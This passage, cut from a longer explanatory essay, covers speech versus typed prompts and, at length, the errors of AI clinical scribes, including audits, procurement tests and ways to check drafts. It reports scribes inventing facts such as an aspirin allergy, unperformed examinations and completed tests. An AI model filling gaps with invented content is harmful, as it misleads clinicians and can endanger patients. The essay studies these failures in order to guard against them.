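| Casual speech, fillers deleted | −7.6% |
| Casual speech, wording tightened | −7.0% or −8.1%, depending on the rewriter |
| Casual speech, condensed | −24.1% |

Deleting the fillers recovered none of the loss. Fillers did some harm when Hu and colleagues added them to a clean written question (−4.4%), but most of the damage from casual speech seems to come from its looser structure, which deleting fillers doesn't fix. Condensing did by far the most harm. It kept only 52% of the original question's tokens, and some of the condensed versions were no longer the same question. Excluding those, the loss was 14.9%, still about twice that of unedited casual speech.

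Models did worse with speech than with typing on tasks where they had to construct an answer, such as arithmetic and coding, but equally well with both on multiple-choice questions. Letting one model reason before it answered nearly eliminated the effect of typing errors but hardly helped with casual speech, and it worsened performance on the condensed version.

The study didn't use real speech, and larger models would probably cope better, so the percentages don't carry over to current assistants. The result for condensing is still a useful warning, because many dictation tools now rewrite what people say. A tool that condenses Ana's rambling request into one sentence may remove the detail that mattered.

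Sending the sound straight to a speech model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Do What I Say*, Züfle, Papi and colleagues (2026) gave two open speech models the same instructions in writing and as recordings of people reading them aloud. When the task was to produce text, both models did better with the written version. On text translation, for example, Qwen2.5-Omni's quality score was 81.4 with written instructions and 71.0 with spoken ones. When the task was to produce speech, the two versions worked about equally well.

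People do say more when they speak. Ponochevnyi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Talk Me Through It*, asked people to imagine a chart and describe it to a virtual assistant. Spoken descriptions averaged 175 words and typed ones 80. But the extra words were not mainly extra specifications:

| Share of descriptions that included | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic parts, such as chart type or axis labels | 82% | 98% |
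| Colour, size or orientation | 24% | 46% |
| Position, order or number of parts | 28% | 45% |
| Self-correction, repetition or comments on their own description | 61% | 20% |

Ponochevnyi and colleagues call the spoken descriptions richer because they contain more kinds of language. The typed descriptions were more often specific, which matters to someone who has to draw the chart. Different people took part in each condition, and the researchers asked clarifying questions during the spoken sessions, which may account for some of the spoken descriptions' length. In a later study, the same people gave instructions both ways, averaging 78 words in their first spoken instructions and 58 in their first typed ones.

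Speech therefore seems most useful when people are still working out what they want or have a lot of background to explain. Remarks they would edit out of a typed message, such as why they changed their minds, can reveal their purpose. Speech works poorly for exact names, figures and technical terms, in noisy places, or with software that struggles with the speaker's accent. One student would talk through a rough idea and then tidy it up by typing. Developers whose tools shorten what people say can also keep the full transcript for the assistant to consult.

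### The case that text is enough

On this view, missing detail is becoming less of a problem because assistants can find more of it themselves. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for equipment that works with "my photography setup" and gets suitable suggestions because ChatGPT remembers the camera from an earlier chat. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that ChatGPT's recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers that shorter prompts focused on the outcome usually work better than long lists of steps. The evidence from messages and images also fits this view, since blunt messages were about as informative as polite ones, and larger models and web search made vague questions less of a problem.

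The argument works well for the request itself. If Ana pastes a letter in Italian after asking for two translations, she doesn't need to type "translate". It also works for facts that are on record somewhere, such as the name of the restaurant.

Assistants infer purposes and limits less reliably. OpenAI advises leaving out the steps but still expects the prompt to describe a good result. Memory can supply only what the user has mentioned before, which may no longer apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that assistants commonly apply stored preferences where they don't belong, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reviews other work with similar findings. Even in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT followed users' preferences only 71.3% of the time in 2026.

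More context can also make an assistant less likely to indicate that it is guessing. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could often identify ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but seldom mentioned the ambiguity when answering. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask a question or say that something was missing, whether or not the original question was ambiguous.

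Better inference has not removed the problem either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol offered both readings two to three times as often as the smaller models from the same companies, but they still left one out in about half of the cases where they could have given both. Those omissions had little to do with text as a medium, since a sentence about the other reading would have fitted easily into the reply. The same is true of Ana's booking, where the assistant could have written "Friday 6 March", the date it had just entered in the restaurant's form.

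## What clinical scribes omit and invent

Unlike Ana's booking assistant, which could have asked her which Friday she meant, a clinical scribe normally can't ask questions. It runs in the background while a doctor and a patient talk, and the doctor's only instruction to it is a tap on "record". The doctor wants a note that the next clinician can safely act on, and assumes without saying so that it will contain everything that matters and nothing that didn't happen.

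Scribes regularly omit and fabricate information. An omission is something important that people said in the consultation but the note leaves out. A fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination, is something in the note that the consultation does not support.

### From the consultation to the signed note

Clinical scribes differ in detail, but *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes a sequence they share, in which each stage works only from the previous stage's output.

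1. A phone or laptop records the sound. Ben says "it hurts here" and points to the inside of his knee. The doctor presses on it, and he winces. The recording contains three words.
2. Software turns the sound into a transcript and works out who said what. It may lose an "mm-hm" here. It may also attribute the doctor's "trouble with stairs?" to Ben, as if he had complained of it.
3. A language model selects what belongs in a note. It should drop the chat about the weather and keep Ben's remark that he has taken up running.
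4. The model rewrites the selection under headings such as History, Examination, Assessment and Plan. "We could try ibuprofen, or just rest it for a couple of weeks" has to become an entry under Plan.
5. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The doctor is then responsible for the note, including any mistakes the software made.

A model can select what belongs in a note and rewrite it in a single pass. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tried separating the two steps. They had a model break each of 25 transcripts into a list of facts and then write the note from the list. Compared with writing the note directly, major fabrications rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, where "major" meant that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The extra step seems to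 have added another chance to lose or distort information, as condensing did for the spoken questions in Hu and colleagues' tests.

Most errors seem to arise after transcription. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes and checked the transcripts separately from the notes. Transcripts from the four scribes that supplied them had an average of 13.9 errors per visit that could have affected the note. Only about a fifth of these, roughly three per visit, reached it, presumably because the language model worked out many garbled words from the context or left the passage out. Yet the notes contained an average of 16.4 errors. That average includes the fifth scribe, which was the least accurate, but one scribe can't account for such a wide gap. Drug names are a partial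 exception, since many of the medication errors appeared to start in the transcript.

### Guessing or leaving a gap

People who miss something in conversation usually say so, with a "huh?" or a "who?", and the other person repeats or clarifies it. An AI scribe benefits when doctor and patient do this for each other, but they won't repeat an answer that only the software failed to pick up. The scribe then has to guess or leave a gap.

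Whether a scribe omits a detail or invents one depends partly on how its developers set it up. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had ten pharmacists act out interviews about a patient's medicines and film them with camera glasses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a form for each of 100 interviews, once from the video and once from the sound alone. It got 98% of the entries right from the video and 81% from the sound alone. Most of the difference came from the strength and form of each medicine, which were often visible on the box but not spoken. Without the video, accuracy on those entries fell from 97% to 28%.

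The scribe could leave blanks when it lacked information, though. Without the picture, it reported an entry as missing in 358 cases and filled in something wrong in 52, compared with 36 when it had the picture. A camera would probably add less to an ordinary consultation, because the pharmacists had the boxes to hand in every interview and the team had tuned its instructions on video.

Asgari and colleagues also tried to encourage this with one revised set of instructions, which told the model to mark the status of a medical problem as "unknown" if the transcript didn't give it. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major fabrications from 4 to 1. They credit the "unknown" option along with a new structure and style guide. It is unclear how much the "unknown" option contributed on its own, because the earlier instructions already told the model to write "not mentioned" where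 the transcript had nothing. The fall in fabrications could also easily be chance.

The revised instructions also told the model to always document whether the patient had drug allergies. This is good practice for a doctor, who can ask again, but a scribe can follow it safely only if it is allowed to enter "not established".

### A census of three products

The most detailed recent audit is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, mostly in August 2026. The consultations comprised 57 recordings of British clinicians talking to actors playing patients, 45 simulated American visits, and 40 consultations written by the team, including 30 with details planted to trip up a scribe. None was live; the team replayed the audio to Scribes B and C and gave Scribe A a transcript. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation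 in different formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

An AI model searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, then kept the 5,898 it rated important enough. Two models from different companies read the full transcript and note and tried to refute each one, and a third model decided when they disagreed. In the end, 618 findings were not refuted. Several searches could find the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimate that these findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

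At least one verified finding appeared in 177 notes (31.3%). The scribes had no patient records, which in a clinic might have supplied names, sexes and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate was 24.8%.

The planted details didn't inflate the result. Notes on the team-written consultations had fewer verified errors than the rest, and notes on the British recordings had the highest rate, 43.4%. By product, the rate ranged from 21.3% of notes for Scribe A to 42.3% for Scribe C, but this isn't a fair comparison because Scribe A never had to recognise speech.

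A physician on the team checked 21 of the findings and upheld 20, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. These checks were small, and both clinicians also accepted as real every proposed error they saw that the models had rejected. The models were therefore stricter than the clinicians, and a more lenient standard would have produced a much higher count. Fox and colleagues develop evaluation tools commercially, though they didn't test any of their own products. They had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so the census can't show whether a scribe makes more errors than the doctor it replaces.

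### How ordinary talk became errors

In one consultation, the clinician proposes a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and then says, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A writes "Thumb spica applied" in the note.

This self-repair is unusually explicit, because the clinician apologises, names the mistake and supplies the replacement. Mishearing can't explain Scribe A's error, because Scribe A worked from a transcript that contained the correction. All 11 findings of this kind come from that one consultation, across two products, and amount to about two distinct errors. They show that the failure can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often. People correct themselves all the time, usually less clearly than this, so a buyer should include in any test a few treatments that the clinician mentions and then retracts.

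In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. A doctor who missed the answer would have asked again, but Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy. Fox and colleagues point out that this could lead someone to withhold aspirin from a patient with a suspected heart attack.

The scribes treated missing names similarly. When one patient's name was inaudible, Scribe C called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug that nobody had mentioned. A scribe connected to the patient's record would normally get the name from there. The record might also list known allergies, but it can't supply the patient's answer to a new question. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes left an unknown detail blank, so these cases don't show how often the scribes guess.

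Notes from ten telephone consultations included physical examination findings. In one consultation, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had an examination section describing the rash. Such a description may be accurate, but under "Examination" it reads as something the clinician saw rather than something the patient reported. In another case, the note presented a temperature the patient had taken at home as the clinician's measurement, and wrongly recorded it as 13.7°C.

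Some notes recorded plans and possibilities as completed actions. When a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, Scribe C listed both as prescriptions. In another consultation, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) still had to be arranged with reception, but Scribe C's note said it was done in the clinic that day. A colleague who reads that a test is done may look for the result, but won't book the test. These two types of error account for 46 findings, of which 44 were rated critical under a written clinical rubric, meaning they could plausibly affect care.

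Clinicians write notes in clipped phrases, which may be part of why scribes drop "we could try" and "you'll need to book" along with other small words. Scribes can also make a firm decision sound tentative. In one of Anderson and colleagues' simulated visits, a doctor treating pneumonia with sepsis decided to admit the patient at once and start a named antibiotic. One scribe wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would begin only if tests confirmed an infection. Anderson and colleagues rated this as the only error in their study that could have been fatal.

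A builder could require the scribe to label each test or treatment as proposed, ordered, done or withdrawn, and to link each label to the transcript sentence that supports it. The revised instructions in Asgari and colleagues' tests similarly required the model to label medical problems as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. The model could still choose the wrong label, but "thumb spica: done" next to "sorry yeah not a thumb spica" would be easy to spot.

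### What scribes leave out

Scribes miss some information because nobody says it aloud. Kuhn lists gestures, findings that the clinician observes but doesn't mention, and the clinician's unspoken reasoning. In *Ambient scribe in general practice* (2026), family doctors often had to add physical examination results themselves because they hadn't described them in enough detail during the visit. Ben's wince would be missing for the same reason. His doctor could say "so it's tender on the inner side", which would also give Ben a chance to correct it.

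Scribes also omit information that is spoken clearly. In Fox and colleagues' census, one clinician tells a patient, "I think your symptoms are suggestive of something called gastroenteritis". Scribe A's note included the advice that followed but not the diagnosis. The census recorded 53 findings of this kind from 22 consultations, all from Scribe A and in both of its note formats, so the format probably contributes. Anderson and colleagues had seen similar gaps in notes that lacked a coherent assessment even though the doctor had explained the suspected diagnosis aloud.

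Allergies and medicines made up the largest group in the census, with 111 findings, including omissions as well as inventions such as the aspirin allergy. One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day and added "that's the full dose". Scribe B's note had "500mg up to four times daily", half that dose. In Anderson and colleagues' study, two scribes left out an aspirin allergy that a pregnant patient had reported.

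A scribe can also record a fact without its urgency. One clinician in the census described sudden weight gain as a warning sign that should prompt urgent contact. Scribe A attached it to the instruction for booking a routine appointment.

### How other audits compare

Several teams have counted such errors in other ways. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real visits into scripts. Researchers and medical residents read the scripts aloud to two scribe products, and the residents then looked for errors in the notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at a Californian health system to rate draft notes from their own visits.

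The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a test by the US Veterans Health Administration in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings. Raters scored the quality of the notes without knowing which came from software.

| Audit | Design | Counted over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
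| Fox and colleagues | Three products, 142 simulated consultations | 565 notes | 31.3% had at least one verified error |
| Biro and colleagues | Two products, 11 scripts from real visits | 44 notes and their 127 errors | 70% of notes had an error; omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five products, 14 simulated visits | Key facts in each visit | 26.3% were missing or wrong; omissions made up 76.3% of errors |
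| Asgari and colleagues | A language model with 18 different set-ups, 25 simulated consultations each | 12,999 sentences in notes and 49,590 in transcripts | 1.47% of note sentences contained fabrications; 3.45% of transcript sentences were wrongly left out |
| Taylor and colleagues | One product, real visits | 356 notes | 18% had omissions and 11.5% had fabrications |
| Veterans Health Administration, from the University of Washington | 11 products and 18 clinicians, five simulated visits | Quality scores | Clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits |

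The percentages differ so much partly because they have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues' small percentages work out at about 0.4 fabricated and 3.8 omitted sentences per note. About one in six of the omissions was major.

Omissions were the most common error in the studies by Biro, Anderson and Taylor and their colleagues, but made up only 23.1% of the findings in Fox and colleagues' census. A strict reviewer can easily argue that a missing fact didn't need to be in the note, and the models in the census rejected most of the omissions they were given. The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to Taylor and colleagues' 18%.

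Taylor and colleagues' study is the best evidence in the table on everyday use because it is the only one in which physicians were seeing real patients. The physicians found no problems in 68% of the notes they rated, but they thought 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. In one case, the scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. The 31 physicians were volunteers, and they rated only about 5% of the notes the scribe produced. They typically relied on their memory of the visit a few hours later. Biro and colleagues point out that omissions are hard to notice this way because the reader has to remember what is missing, so the true error rate may be higher.

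The comparison with clinicians is harder to interpret. According to epocrates, the largest gap was for a back pain visit recorded with background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and scribes 20.3. NEJM Clinician reports that two of the five recordings included accented speech and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. The clinicians used the same recordings, so the test was fair in that respect. But they weren't writing at the end of a busy day about patients they had just seen, and a doctor would normally edit a scribe's draft. The scores also reflect how well organised and useful a note was, so they don't show how many facts it omitted or invented.

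The age of the studies also matters. Biro and colleagues submitted their paper in August 2024, Taylor and colleagues collected their data that summer, and Anderson and colleagues finished testing in February 2025. Only the census is known to have tested products from the second half of 2026.

### What Ontario tested

Ontario's government found similar errors when it was choosing scribes for doctors to buy, and approved the products anyway. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes the test. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings. The vendors produced the notes on their own and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. Medical professionals then assessed the notes.

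All 20 approved vendors had submitted notes with errors:

- Nine had fabrications, such as a referral for therapy, or the statement that the doctor had found "no masses", when the recording mentioned neither.
- Twelve had a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

These are counts of vendors, and two recordings are too few to show how often the products make mistakes. A single hard-to-hear drug name could account for many of the twelve. On the other hand, nobody watched the vendors produce the notes, and the Auditor General warns that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result.

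The vendor scoring is more worrying than the errors. Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, about 4%, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Vendors needed 371 points to pass but had no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still pass. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 on accuracy.

The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that these errors occurred in testing, not in appointments (*AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, Canadian HR Reporter). That is true, but the province then approved the products that made them. The consultant Will Falk made a stronger objection in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026). He said that the test described scribes from 2024, that newer ones are better, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. He accepted that scribes probably still hallucinate, and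 the 2026 census supports this, though it tested unnamed products that may not be on Ontario's list.

Doctors who use scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the bigger problem was the agency's reliance on vendors' reports about their own products. Buying a scribe is one of the few occasions when someone can compare its notes with a known recording before patients are involved. To use that opportunity, a buyer should test the products itself on more than two recordings and set a minimum accuracy score.

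### Time saved and burnout

The measured benefits of scribes are real but fairly small. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 238 physicians, some of whom were given one of two scribes, Nabla or DAX, for two months. Compared with the control group, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla, while the 1.7% fall with DAX could easily have been chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving per recorded visit may have been larger. Scores for stress and burnout improved with both scribes, and users gained nearly three points more than the control group on a 50-point scale of wellbeing at work. However, users knew they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers. They also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". A larger study that Kuhn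 reviews found modest average time savings, with more benefit in primary care than for specialists, and no reduction in the time doctors spent on records after hours.

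## How to check a scribe's note and read its error rate

A scribe saves time only if the doctor can check its draft faster than they could write the note themselves. How closely they need to check depends on how often drafts are wrong, and published error rates range from 1.47% to 70%. Differences between products explain some of that range, but much of it comes from how strict the reviewers were and what they divided the number of errors by.

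### The same notes under two instructions

Fox and colleagues measured the effect of reviewer strictness using 115 notes, a fifth of those in their census of three scribes. The AI search had proposed 1,295 possible errors in these notes. In the census, the reviewing models had to reject a proposed error if they could find any defensible reason to. One of those models, Claude Opus 5, then judged all 1,295 again with the same transcripts, notes and settings, but this time it had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

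| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling splits, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review upheld all 134 errors that the strict panel had upheld, plus 889 more. The share upheld rose most for text under the wrong heading, from 4.3% to 88.5%, because this error is easy to excuse but most people would still want it fixed.

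The strict rate is closer to the share of notes with an error nobody could defend, and the lenient rate is closer to the share a careful doctor would want to edit, so neither is the one true error rate. The lenient rate also comes from a single model, which may have agreed too readily. A buyer can't compare 28% for one product with 55% for another without knowing who or what reviewed the notes, because changing the reviewing model made that much difference on identical notes.

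In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the scribe company Augnito found a similar effect. Their first automated checker flagged anything the transcript didn't state explicitly. A revised one accepted reasonable clinical inference and could look up medical terms, and the share of statements flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%, which the researchers take as support for the revised checker, but the annotators and the checker may have flagged different statements. The revised rules also accept "likely peptic ulcer disease" when a patient describes burning pain and takes antacids, even if the doctor never named it, so the checker could accept a diagnosis that the doctor had ruled out and would call a fabrication.

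### Why an omission is harder to confirm than a wrong dose

In the full census, the strict panel upheld 32.2% of proposed errors in doses and measurements, 24.6% of proposed fabrications and 6.1% of proposed omissions. A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by comparing two numbers, but confirming an omission means deciding whether the fact mattered, whether this kind of note needed it, and whether it appears elsewhere in the note.

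Fox and colleagues had a model re-read 40 of the rejected omissions. It judged 17 unimportant and 9 unnecessary in that kind of note. In 10 cases, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. One fact had never come up in the consultation, and the model judged that the panel had wrongly rejected the other three.

These judgements help explain why omissions made up a much smaller share of errors in the census than in human audits. If the panel had upheld omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest category of error.

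### What the percentage is a percentage of

A rate per sentence looks much smaller than a rate per note. Asgari and colleagues found fabrications in 1.47% of note sentences. If a note has n sentences and each has the same independent probability p of containing a fabrication, the chance that the note contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one error is 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. The length of 30 sentences is an assumption, based on the study's average of 29. At 60 sentences, the chance would be 59%.

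The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful, because one inaudible answer can produce several wrong sentences. The 191 sentences with fabrications came from 450 notes. If those sentences had come three to a note, only 14% of the notes would have contained any. In the census, about 265 distinct errors fell in 177 of the 565 notes. If the errors had been scattered at random, they would have appeared in about 210 notes, so they clustered somewhat, but the formula is still usable as a rough guide.

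Asgari and colleagues' 3.45% omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, while their 1.47% fabrication rate is a share of note sentences. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) quotes the two rates as if both came from the same 13,000 note sentences, which makes omissions look a little over twice as common as fabrications. There were actually about nine times as many omissions (1,712) as fabrications (191).

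An error rate from a small sample is also imprecise. The re-review covered 115 notes, and the 95% confidence interval for its strict rate was 20.5% to 36.6%. A hospital that tests two scribes on that many notes can't reliably tell them apart if their error rates differ by ten percentage points.

### How often physicians' notes have the same fault

A scribe's error rate is hard to interpret without the error rate of the notes it replaces. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI scribe's notes with physicians' notes for the same 97 visits. Suki, which makes the scribe, ran the study. Reviewers who didn't know which notes were the scribe's found fabrications in 31% of them and in 20% of the physicians' notes.

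The gap between those figures is more informative than either alone, because the same reviewers applied the same standard to both. But the physicians, one for each of five specialties, had not been at the visits. They wrote from recordings and transcripts, so the rate for doctors writing about their own patients could be higher or lower than 20%. The notes date from October 2024. Reviewers preferred the scribe's notes overall, by 47% to 39%.

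Other comparisons also show errors in human notes. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, notes that clinicians wrote from transcripts contained slightly more fabrications than the model's notes but fewer omissions. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the census, Fox, Markham and colleagues had AI models check 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 in one collection and 7.1 in the other. This standard is demanding, because clinicians deliberately leave things out of a good short note. But researchers often score scribes against these notes, so a scribe can lose marks when it is right and the clinician's note is wrong.

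### How far clinicians agree

Clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error. In a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, cited in the census, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

How often reviewers agree that an error matters depends on the kind of error. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), pairs of reviewers read 117 answers to medical questions, each with a planted error, and judged whether the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed on 69.2% of the answers. Excluding four types of error, including overconfidence and unnecessary extra diagnoses, they agreed on 84%. They agreed strongly that wrong doses could matter.

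A high agreement figure can also mislead. The counts in *CARE* (2026) show two clinicians agreeing on 97% of 465 sentences from simulated visits, mostly because both left nearly all of them unmarked. Of the 36 sentences that at least one clinician marked as fabricated, both marked only 24. In another collection, both marked 4 of 14 such sentences.

Suki's own results conflict. Palm and colleagues reported very high agreement on fabrications, 0.94 by their measure. Suki's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* later reported that raters of 84 paired notes couldn't agree on what a hallucination was. A hospital running its own test should have two clinicians mark the same notes, and it should report how many errors both found.

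### What automated checkers catch and miss

Many vendors and buyers now rely on a second language model to compare the note with the transcript. To test such checkers, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. The flawed note either lacked a fact or had one added or altered. They measured how often a checker rated the flawed note below the sound one, where 0.5 is chance. Eight simple checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

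A checker in use sees only one note, which is harder. The best of the eight checkers that kept false alarms under 10% flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the instructions or asking eight times hardly helped. When asked whether anything is missing, the model has no specific statement to look up in the transcript, as it would when checking for an invented one.

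Detection improved when the checker listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged | Cost per note | What the doctor gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |
| One prompt, with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

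Suppose 15.4% of notes have an omission, as in the census, and the single prompt checks 1,000 of them. It would flag about 57 of the 154 notes with an omission and about 52 of the others. Of the 891 notes it passed, 97 (11%) would still have an omission. A doctor who relaxed because the checker found nothing would be relying on a drop in the chance of an omission from 15% to 11%.

Real notes are even harder to check. At the same settings, the two methods flagged 22.4% and 44.2% of census notes in which the panel had verified no error, though some of those notes may have had omissions that the panel rejected. A hospital would therefore have to reset the thresholds on its own notes. Both methods also missed nearly every fact that was absent from its proper place but appeared elsewhere. Of 57 such cases, the first method caught none and the second caught four. If the allergy list is blank, a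 reader can easily overlook an allergy mentioned only in the reasoning behind a prescription.

Fabrication checkers raise false alarms. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), only 57% of the sentences flagged by an automated checker were judged to be fabrications after adjudication. Most of the rest were ordinary clinical summary, such as standard wording for a normal examination. Six were speech-recognition or speaker-labelling errors, including a 4 mg dose of Lasix that doesn't exist. These counted as false alarms because the model that wrote the note didn't cause them, but the dose would be just as wrong for the patient.

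Unlike the machines, people may catch omissions about as often as other errors. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions and about the same share of other errors. They missed most errors of both kinds, which is a poor result for anyone who relies on a physician's signature as the safeguard.

### An order for checking the draft

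The checks below start with details that can cause harm and are quick to confirm. Their order draws on where the census found errors. Nobody has tested whether doctors who follow this order catch more errors, and the census didn't measure what doctors catch now.

1. Allergies and medicines. Check each drug, dose and frequency, and whether the patient actually answered the allergy question. The census found about 47 distinct errors here, across all three products. One note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned.
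2. Identity. Check the name and sex, and that each fact belongs to the right person. The census found about 49 distinct errors in names and sex, but a scribe connected to the patient's record should need only a glance. Family history takes longer. One note gave a grandmother's cancer to the patient's mother.
3. Examination findings. For each one, ask "Did I examine that today?" The evidence is about 13 distinct errors from telephone consultations, so this matters most after a remote visit. Standard phrases for a normal examination also need a look, because reviewers tend to accept them whether or not the examination took place.
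4. Done against planned. Look at the verb attached to every test, referral and prescription. The strict panel upheld only 4.5% of proposed errors of this kind, the lowest share of any type, so the census probably undercounts them. Asgari and colleagues also found major fabrications most often in the plan.
5. Retracted statements. If the plan changed during the visit, search the note for the abandoned treatment. The evidence here is the weakest, a single consultation in the census, but the check takes seconds.
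6. What is missing. Before opening the draft, list what the note must contain, such as the working diagnosis, the warning signs the patient should watch for and the follow-up. Then look for each item where a colleague would look for it. This borrows the method that helped the automated checkers, which may or may not help a person as much.

The last step, looking for omissions, takes the most work. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* points out that it brings back part of the effort the scribe was meant to remove. Omissions are easier to look for right after the visit than at the end of the day.

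### Links and honest blanks

A scribe can make most of these checks faster by linking each line of the note to the words that support it. The link should open the recording as well as the transcript, because a misheard dose will be wrong in both the transcript and the note.

Such links help only with what is in the note. Asgari and colleagues' review tool also showed the closest match in the note for each transcript sentence. A product could similarly highlight clinical statements missing from the note. Their transcripts averaged 110 sentences, about four of which were wrongly left out, so the product would have to filter out the small talk first.

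Gaps in the note need labels too, because a blank could mean "no known allergies", "not asked" or "asked, answer inaudible", and each calls for a different action. If the scribe invents an answer instead of marking it inaudible, the doctor has no reason to telephone the patient and ask.

### Speaking for the record

Links and labels can't recover what nobody said, so Microsoft asks nurses who use its Dragon Copilot scribe to say their findings aloud. In its guide, nurses start by recording simple observations alone, then practise conversations with a colleague. With a patient, they explain the technology, ask permission and warn that "you'll hear me either repeat your answers or say some things out loud". For example, when a patient rates his pain at 7, the nurse replies, "So your pain is a 7 out of 10."

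The guide's sample notes also show that even when a nurse speaks her findings aloud, reviewers could disagree about whether her words support the note. In one example, a nurse says that the patient's bowel sounds are normal, and the note reads "All quadrants normoactive". Most nurses would accept this, but a strict reviewer might object that she never said she had listened to all four quadrants.

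Speaking for the record also changes the conversation, because some of the nurse's words are meant for the software. In one of the guide's dialogues, a patient has a bad headache that feels different from her usual migraines. The nurse examines her and says, "No focal deficits." The patient asks, "That's good, right?" and the nurse has to explain, but an anxious patient might not ask. Saying "your strength is the same on both sides" is better because the patient can understand it and the scribe can still use it.

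The guide allows nurses to record some findings, such as crackles in the lungs, away from the patient. This avoids alarming anyone, but the patient can't correct what she doesn't hear. Other observations are hard to say aloud. Saying "You seem reluctant to take this" may start a useful conversation or embarrass the patient into agreeing. If a nurse suspects that the husband sitting beside the patient is causing her bruises, the nurse will have to write that part of the note herself.

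## When an assistant should ask and when it should proceed

A clinical scribe normally has nobody to ask, but most assistants can ask the user at any time. When Ana typed "book the italian again for next friday", her assistant could have asked whether she meant the 6th or the 13th. It guessed the 6th and was wrong, but that alone doesn't show that it should have asked. Answering questions about everything she left open, including the time, the table and the name for the booking, could have been as much work for her as phoning the restaurant herself.

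### What a question is worth

The value of asking is how much better the expected result becomes once the assistant knows the answer, before subtracting the cost of the question. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it like this, with the notation slightly simplified:

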